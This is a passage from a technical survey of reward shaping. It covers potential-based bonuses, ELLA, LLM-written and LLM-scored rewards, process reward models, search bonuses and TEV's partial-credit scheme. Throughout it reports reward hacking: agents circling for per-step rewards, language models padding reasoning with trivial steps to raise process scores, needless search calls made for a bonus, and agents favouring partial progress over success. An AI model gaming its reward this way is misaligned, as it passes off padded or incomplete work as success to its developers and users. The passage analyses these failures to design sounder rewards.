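where h is the history of states the agent has visited, c(h) is the number of subgoals it has reached in the given order, and η is a weight. Ten people each chose two subgoals for moving through four connected rooms and for steering a ball round obstacles ("pinball"). Five others described in words how they would teach a robot arm to pick up an object and move it. All five gave the same two subgoals, which were to reach the object and then to grasp it.

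Okudo and Yamada compared this method with no shaping, with a count of random subgoals, and with a naive potential that was positive only while the agent was at a subgoal. The table shows how much training each method needed to reach a chosen standard, measured in episodes for the first two tasks and in epochs, which are longer, for the robot arm.

| Task and standard | No shaping | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | Naive potential |
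|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, under 50 steps | 53.9 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 376 |
| Pinball, under 1,000 steps | 101 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 110 | 75.1 | 175 | 189 |

People's subgoals gave the best average in every task, but only the robot arm task provides evidence that people chose them well. In the other two tasks, random subgoals did about as well. Okudo and Yamada explain that about 65% of the random subgoals in the four rooms task, and 20% in pinball, happened to lie on an optimal path, while none did in the robot arm task. Even in the robot arm task, the advantage of people's subgoals over no shaping was not statistically significant.

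The naive potential did badly in the four rooms because it penalizes the agent for leaving the subgoal. The agent gains γη on entering the subgoal and loses η on leaving it. At the end of training, agents with this potential still took 552 steps on average, compared with 24.9 without shaping. The optimal policy was the same in both cases, so the shaped agents had failed to learn it. A count-based potential avoids the problem because it stays high after the agent leaves.

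The weight η also strongly affected learning speed. The best value in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the goal reward. In the four-rooms task, a weight as large as the goal reward could make learning worse.

Okudo and Yamada's proof of policy invariance assumes that the task never ends. In an episodic task, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero, but their published algorithm omits this step. Without it, a potential above 0.240 for the side room in the corridor would make the detour optimal. The omission probably had little effect on their navigation results, because two subgoals added at most 2% of the goal reward to the potential.

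### Taking the bonuses back

Another approach is to give ordinary bonuses and subtract them later. *ELLA* gives bonuses for completing simple instructions and subtracts them if the episode succeeds. By design, it leaves them in place if the episode fails. Subtracting them after failures as well would make every failed episode return zero, which might remove much of the incentive to complete the simple instructions.

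To stop the agent from preferring a failure with many bonuses, *ELLA* limits the size of each bonus, λ:

λ < γ^H·r_H/|G_ℓ|

H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and |G_ℓ| is the number of simple instructions. The bonuses together are then worth less than even the latest success. In the corridor with one subgoal and a limit of 50 steps, the bonus must be below 0.077. If the designer knows that an optimal policy needs only ten steps, the bonus can be anything below 0.599. This knowledge can matter in practice, because small bonuses are safer but may be too weak to help. In one of *ELLA*'s test tasks, with 36 simple instructions and a limit of 128 steps, the general formula allows a bonus of only about 0.015, while success gave a reward of at least 2.

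The guarantee applies to states from which the agent can still complete the task. The proof compares failures with successes the agent can rely on, so it doesn't establish what an agent should do when even the best policy will probably fail.

*ELLA* also estimates which subgoals are relevant. It first treats every simple instruction as relevant to every task. After each success, it keeps only the simple instructions that the agent has completed in every successful attempt at that task. An agent that visits a red ball and a grey box on its first success, but only the red ball on its second, will stop receiving a bonus for the box. This method needs repeated successes at the same task, and *ELLA* gained little in a test with more than 1.5 million possible instructions. It learned faster than PPO alone in several other tasks, including one where the agent had to find a key of the right colour.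 *ELLA* also needs examples that show when a simple instruction is complete. About 2,000 were enough to preserve its performance in one test, but 500 were not.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, subtract the bonuses at the end of every episode, including failures. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, is for rewards that encourage exploration, but it works equally well for subgoals. If F_n is the bonus on step n, counting from zero, and the episode has N steps, the shaping reward on the last step is

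−(γ^(1−N)F₀ + γ^(2−N)F₁ + … + γ^(−1)F_{N−2})

After discounting, this exactly cancels everything the agent received earlier. The table compares the methods for a bonus of 0.2 in the corridor's side room. The direct walk returns 0.630 under every method.

| Method | Reaching the bonus | Each later step | Entering the goal | Return with the detour | Return if the agent takes the bonus and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
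| Plain one-time bonus | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.668 | 0.155 |
| Potential that counts subgoals | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.513 | 0 |
| *ELLA* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.513 | 0.155 |
| Forbes and colleagues | 0.2 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.513 | 0 |

Forbes and colleagues' guarantee holds for bonuses of any size, and without an estimate of how long the task takes, as long as a bonus does not depend on what the agent does afterwards. An ordinary subgoal bonus meets this condition, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that a reward given retroactively may not.

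Delaying the subtraction helps because the agent can follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that the subtraction will cancel them. But the delay also increases the final penalty. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.005 on the first step of a 640-step episode becomes a penalty of about 3.1 on the last. An agent may therefore learn to avoid the places where episodes tend to end, including the goal. To counter this, Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each reward so that the usual reward is about zero throughout the episode.

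Both versions were tested in a grid where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a bonus for visiting each position, which shrank with every repeat visit in the same episode. With the largest bonus, agents that kept their bonuses settled on a policy after 6.07 million training steps and then needed 62.0 steps per episode. Agents with the normalised version settled after 1.26 million steps and needed 51.2 per episode. Agents with the unnormalised version or with no bonus never learned the task. But with the smallest bonus, the plain version learned slightly faster than the normalised one, possibly because the agent discovered too early that the bonuses would not last. The reported spread is between 16 parallel processes, not independent training runs, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

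*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the method by letting the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as this happens exactly once and not before the agent receives it. For example, subtracting the side-room bonus of 0.2 three steps later would reduce the agent's reward on that step by 0.233 and leave the goal reward unchanged. Subtracting it immediately would cancel the bonus before it could guide the agent. In some tests, versions that subtracted bonuses before the end of the episode did better than both the original method and the plain bonuses.

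## Progress and milestone rewards written by language models or used to train them

Designers have usually chosen the distance measure, the subgoals and the size of each bonus by hand. A language model can now do much of this work from a written description of the task. Language models can also be the agents that need shaping, because developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with a single reward at the end.

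### Reward functions written as code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to write reward functions in Python for grid tasks. After every step, each function receives the agent's action, the task reward and facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It also receives a dictionary that keeps its contents until the episode ends and can hold the flags needed for one-time bonuses.

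Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, using either no shaping, a shaping function that a language model wrote from a single request, one that the model had revised, or one written by hand. Before each of up to three revisions, they trained an agent for 500 episodes, then sent the model its old code, the agent's success rate and average reward, and automatic warnings about likely faults. The table shows success rates averaged over ten runs.

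| Task | No shaping | Single request | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

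The 58.3% success rate for single requests on the larger key-and-door task is an average of results from very good and very bad functions. Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across ten agents trained with the same function, compared with 47.5 points across ten different functions.

One of the bad reward functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent trained with it walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because the frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves forward on three steps out of four can earn about 1.5 by circling indefinitely. Reaching the goal earns at most 1, so circling is better unless the time limit is near.

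Another function had sensible one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but it also paid 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. Holding the key forever was worth 1, as much as the goal. An agent trained briefly with this function succeeded 29% of the time. The model removed the repeated reward in its first revision, and later versions tried bonuses for exploring new parts of the grid. The final version kept the one-time bonuses and added a penalty for staying still too long, and its agent succeeded 99% of the time.

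Shaping did not help in every task. In the four-room task, even the rewards written by hand lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%. The only subgoal in that task is the goal itself, so there is no key or door to reward on the way. In the lava task, rewards from single requests did much worse than no shaping, although results without shaping also varied widely between runs. Success rates alone can't show whether these rewards changed the optimal policy or only made it harder to learn.

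### How much the diagnosis adds

When revising a function, the model received the results of a trial run and a fixed list of common mistakes, such as rewarding every step. It had neither in the single requests. To separate the effects of the two, Wang and colleagues repeated the revisions with less information.

With only the success rate and average reward, agents succeeded 68.6% of the time on the larger key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. Adding the fixed list of general advice, but not the warnings about the particular function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, so the general advice accounts for much of the improvement. The complete method did better still, but its lead over the fixed list alone was not statistically clear.

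In a stricter comparison, the single request included the same advice and a full description of the programming interface. Revision raised the result for Haiku's functions from 79.2% to 94.6% on the key-and-door task but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% on the corridor task. For Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, revision raised the corridor result from 84.2% to 99.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved 99.5% on the key-and-door task without revision. None of the six differences between results before and after revision, across three models and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

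Wang and colleagues also tried generating two functions, keeping the better one and revising it twice without any specific warnings. With the same number of requests and training episodes as the diagnostic method, this approach achieved 98.4% on the key-and-door task and 61.7% on the corridor task. The diagnostic method achieved 94.6% and 46.5%, but chance could explain both differences.

Some of the warnings were also wrong. One rule reported a likely fault whenever the average reward exceeded 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. In simulated running and hopping tasks, which have no success criterion, the software always recorded a success rate of zero. The rule therefore fired on every round and led the model to remove useful rewards. The hopping agent scored 525 with this method, compared with 882 without shaping for the same total training.

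In a test with three runs on the corridor task, success rose from 71% to 100% without that rule. But it fell to 18% without a different rule, even though the trial runs were too short for this second rule ever to fire. Differences this large can evidently arise by chance in so few runs.

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can write useful milestone rewards and that warning it about repeated rewards helps. They are weaker evidence that diagnosing each reward function helps, and diagnosis can't guarantee that the final function has the right optimal policy.

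### Models that supply a potential

A designer can limit the damage from a language model's mistakes by using its output as a potential. By the invariance theorem, a wrong potential can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy, as long as the shaping rewards cancel.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a small model that accepts images and text. The model compares two camera images of a robot and chooses the one closer to a described goal. A neural network learns a score r for each image from these choices, with the probability of preferring image i to image j given by

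e^(rᵢ)/(e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

The potential is 0.9/(1 + e^(−r)), except in terminal states, where it is zero. The potential stays below 0.9, so no shaping reward can cancel a goal reward of 1.

The model's accuracy in choosing between images ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks. Always choosing the image in the same position would have given 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, agents with the potential did better on average than agents with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly in the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, interfered with learning in three of five tasks.

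In a further test, the researchers replaced the model with exact measurements and deliberately reversed some of the answers. Learning clearly sped up only once accuracy reached about 60%. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered agents away from their goal. They learned more slowly than unshaped agents early in training but still learned to open a door, which supports the theory well.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4o write the potential as code. The model divides a robot task into subtasks, writes a function that identifies the current one, and combines progress on all of them into one number, Φ(s). On two difficult tasks, agents with this potential succeeded nearly every time, while the competing methods' success rates stayed below 15%.

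Another experiment used Φ(s) itself as the reward at every step. The success rate first rose and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. Since the later behaviour received more reward despite succeeding less often, the fault was in the reward rather than the learning. The result is similar to an agent waiting beside its goal to collect a reward for being close.

A potential can lose its guarantee when the subgoal changes. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose that a language model should list subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one, g, from 0 to 1. Their shaping reward is

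F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They argue that this preserves the optimal policies however wrong the scores are. But once the agent completes g, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), the score on the new subgoal g′, instead of Φ(s′, g), so the two terms don't cancel. The score should be near 1 for a completed subgoal and near 0 for a new one, so the difference acts as a one-time bonus for completing g.

This can cause the same detour as an ordinary bonus. Suppose the model wrongly lists the corridor's side room as a subgoal, and the agent gets there on step 6. If the score drops by x when the subgoal changes, the agent gains 0.95⁶x = 0.735x. The detour reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.117, so it becomes optimal if x is above 0.159. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

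Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically on a three-state task, but the test included no change of subgoal. They ran their training experiment without the shaping reward, because querying the model for scores at every step would have taken weeks on their computer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether the scores help.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave up policy invariance. They trained language models to complete household tasks and science experiments described in text. A separate, fixed model judged which milestone the agent had reached, using a list prepared from the task description and one successful attempt. The milestone's position on the list gave a potential from 0 to 1.

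Their shaping reward has the usual form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but they discount later rewards by γρ per step, where ρ is between 0 and 1. This extra discount prevents the potentials from cancelling. The state k steps later contributes

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1) × its potential

to the return, so an agent can gain by reaching a high potential early and staying there. A wrong judgment therefore becomes part of what the agent is trying to maximise. In a separate test, the judging model identified the right milestone 87% of the time for household tasks and 70% for science tasks.

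Success rates nevertheless rose by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over outcome-only rewards in all six combinations of agent and environment. So fairly accurate milestones can help even without a guarantee. But the potentials may not account for the whole gain, because the new method also credited each step separately, while the outcome-only method gave every step in an attempt the same credit.

| System | What the model supplies | Protection from a wrong estimate |
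|---|---|---|
| *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* | Choices between images | Cancelling potentials, zero at the end, with a limit on their size |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Code for overall progress | Cancelling potentials |
| Hounwanou and colleagues | Progress on the current subgoal | Cancelling potentials, except when the subgoal changes |
| Zhao and colleagues | The latest milestone reached | Only the accuracy of the judgments |

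### Rewards for reasoning steps and search calls

A language model solving a mathematics problem may be rewarded only for its final answer. Researchers can add a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Summing these scores makes the reward repeatable, so the language model can earn more by adding steps. If a trivial but correct step scores 0.9, ten more such steps add 9 to the total, compared with a reward of 1 for the right answer.

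Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that models learned to repeat trivial steps. It helped to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel in the total, so a chain of reasoning no longer gets more reward just for being longer.

Another solution is to score the reasoning as a whole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on pairs of reasoning traces that both reached the correct answer. The preferred trace was the better organised, more coherent and less repetitive one. An agent gets one score for the whole trace, so it can't collect the score again by repeating a step, and repetition should lower the score. Adding this reward to training improved performance by up to 3.9%. But the reward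 model can make mistakes, and this reward has no invariance guarantee.

One-time bonuses can also encourage a model to use a tool. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trains a language model to look up information and gives it a one-time bonus for making at least one search call. Extra searches don't increase the bonus, but the model may search even when it could answer without searching, much as the agent in the corridor may visit the side room.

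With the bonus, a search can increase the model's expected reward even when it makes a correct answer less likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and irrelevant results lower the chance of giving one from 90% to 85%, any bonus above 0.05 outweighs the loss. *R1-Searcher* uses the bonus only to get the model to start searching, then removes it in a later stage of training and rewards correct answers instead.

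### Partial credit that ranks success first

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, trained language models on long computing tasks using a weaker guarantee than policy invariance. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy sales records into a clean database. Hu and colleagues created each task by damaging correct data in known ways, so they knew the correct result at every stage.

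Their potential measures how much of the work is correct, from 0 at the start to 1 when everything is complete. It is a weighted sum over stages, and the credit for a stage can't exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on. Correct-looking totals calculated from a wrong table therefore earn nothing. The shaping reward is a quarter of the change in potential after each turn, without discounting. These changes add up to a quarter of the final potential, so the whole attempt earns

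R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25·Φ(final state)

Preserving the optimal policies exactly would require setting the final potential to zero, and every failed attempt would then earn the same total reward. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes several attempts at a task and learns from how each one's reward differs from the group's average, so it would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

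Before training, a model with 27 billion parameters passed about 3% of Hu and colleagues' tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard for it, a group of 24 attempts would contain no success about 46% of the time, and uneven difficulty would raise that share. Partial credit lets the algorithm learn from groups without a success. In 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task, every attempt earned zero from the pass-or-fail reward, but the potential differed between attempts in every group.

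A passing attempt always has a potential of 1, so it earns 1.25. A failing attempt earns at most 0.25, which can happen when the agent finishes the work but runs out of time to submit it. Partial progress therefore never lifts a failed attempt's score above a successful one's.

### When that ranking is not enough

An agent usually has to choose between policies that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and the ranking of individual attempts doesn't settle that choice. If a policy passes with probability p and its failures have an average potential of m, its expected reward is

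1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)m

Suppose one policy passes 19% of the time and makes no progress when it fails, so its expected reward is 0.238. Another policy never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.96, which is worth 0.240, so the shaped reward favours it over the first.

Hu and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. If the less successful policy passes with probability p₁, the shaped reward can prefer it only when the other policy's advantage in success rate is below

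0.2(1 − p₁)

The possible error is therefore largest when the less successful policy rarely passes, which is also when the agent most needs partial credit. If some policy can pass every time, it earns the maximum of 1.25, so the ranking is enough to keep it optimal. While learning, however, the agent may still prefer the less successful of two imperfect policies.

The problem can also arise late in an attempt. Suppose the work has a potential of 0.9 but can't pass as it stands, and the only repair will either make it pass or destroy it completely. Leaving the work alone earns 0.225, so the repair is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 18% of the time. Under the task reward alone, any chance of success would justify trying it. Some users might prefer to keep the partial result, but that is a different objective from passing.

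Reducing the weight on progress from 0.25 to 0.05 would lower the largest possible error in comparing success rates from 20 percentage points to about 5. The smaller weight would lose little of the signal in groups with no successes, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which cancels the weight. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 throughout and did not tune it.

In those groups the potential is the whole objective, so its accuracy matters more than the ranking. Hu and colleagues tried to cheat each scoring program in 14 ways and rejected any task in which a cheat earned credit. They also required the potential to fall when completed work was damaged, and kept the program that measures progress separate from the pass/fail check. These precautions reduce the risk of rewarding false progress, but they can't remove the incentive to prefer safe partial progress to a risky success.

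After training, the 27-billion-parameter model passed more often on all four test sets. Its success rate rose from 12% to 16% on 18 computing and mathematics tasks, and from 76.4% to 79.4% on 89 shorter tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It showed no sign of giving up successes for partial progress. But these figures compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so a reward with less distortion might still have produced more successes.

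Hu and colleagues compared rewards directly on a model with 9 billion parameters. With the pass-or-fail reward alone, the model solved one of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, the same as before training. With the progress reward it solved two, and its average partial score rose from 0.25 to 0.29. Rewarding the potential itself after every turn gave the same average score but only one solved task, and more attempts reached the length limit before submitting their work. That version also ignored all later rewards when assigning credit to a turn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewarding changes in potential. A gain of one task is also too small to show that the weaker guarantee is enough in practice.
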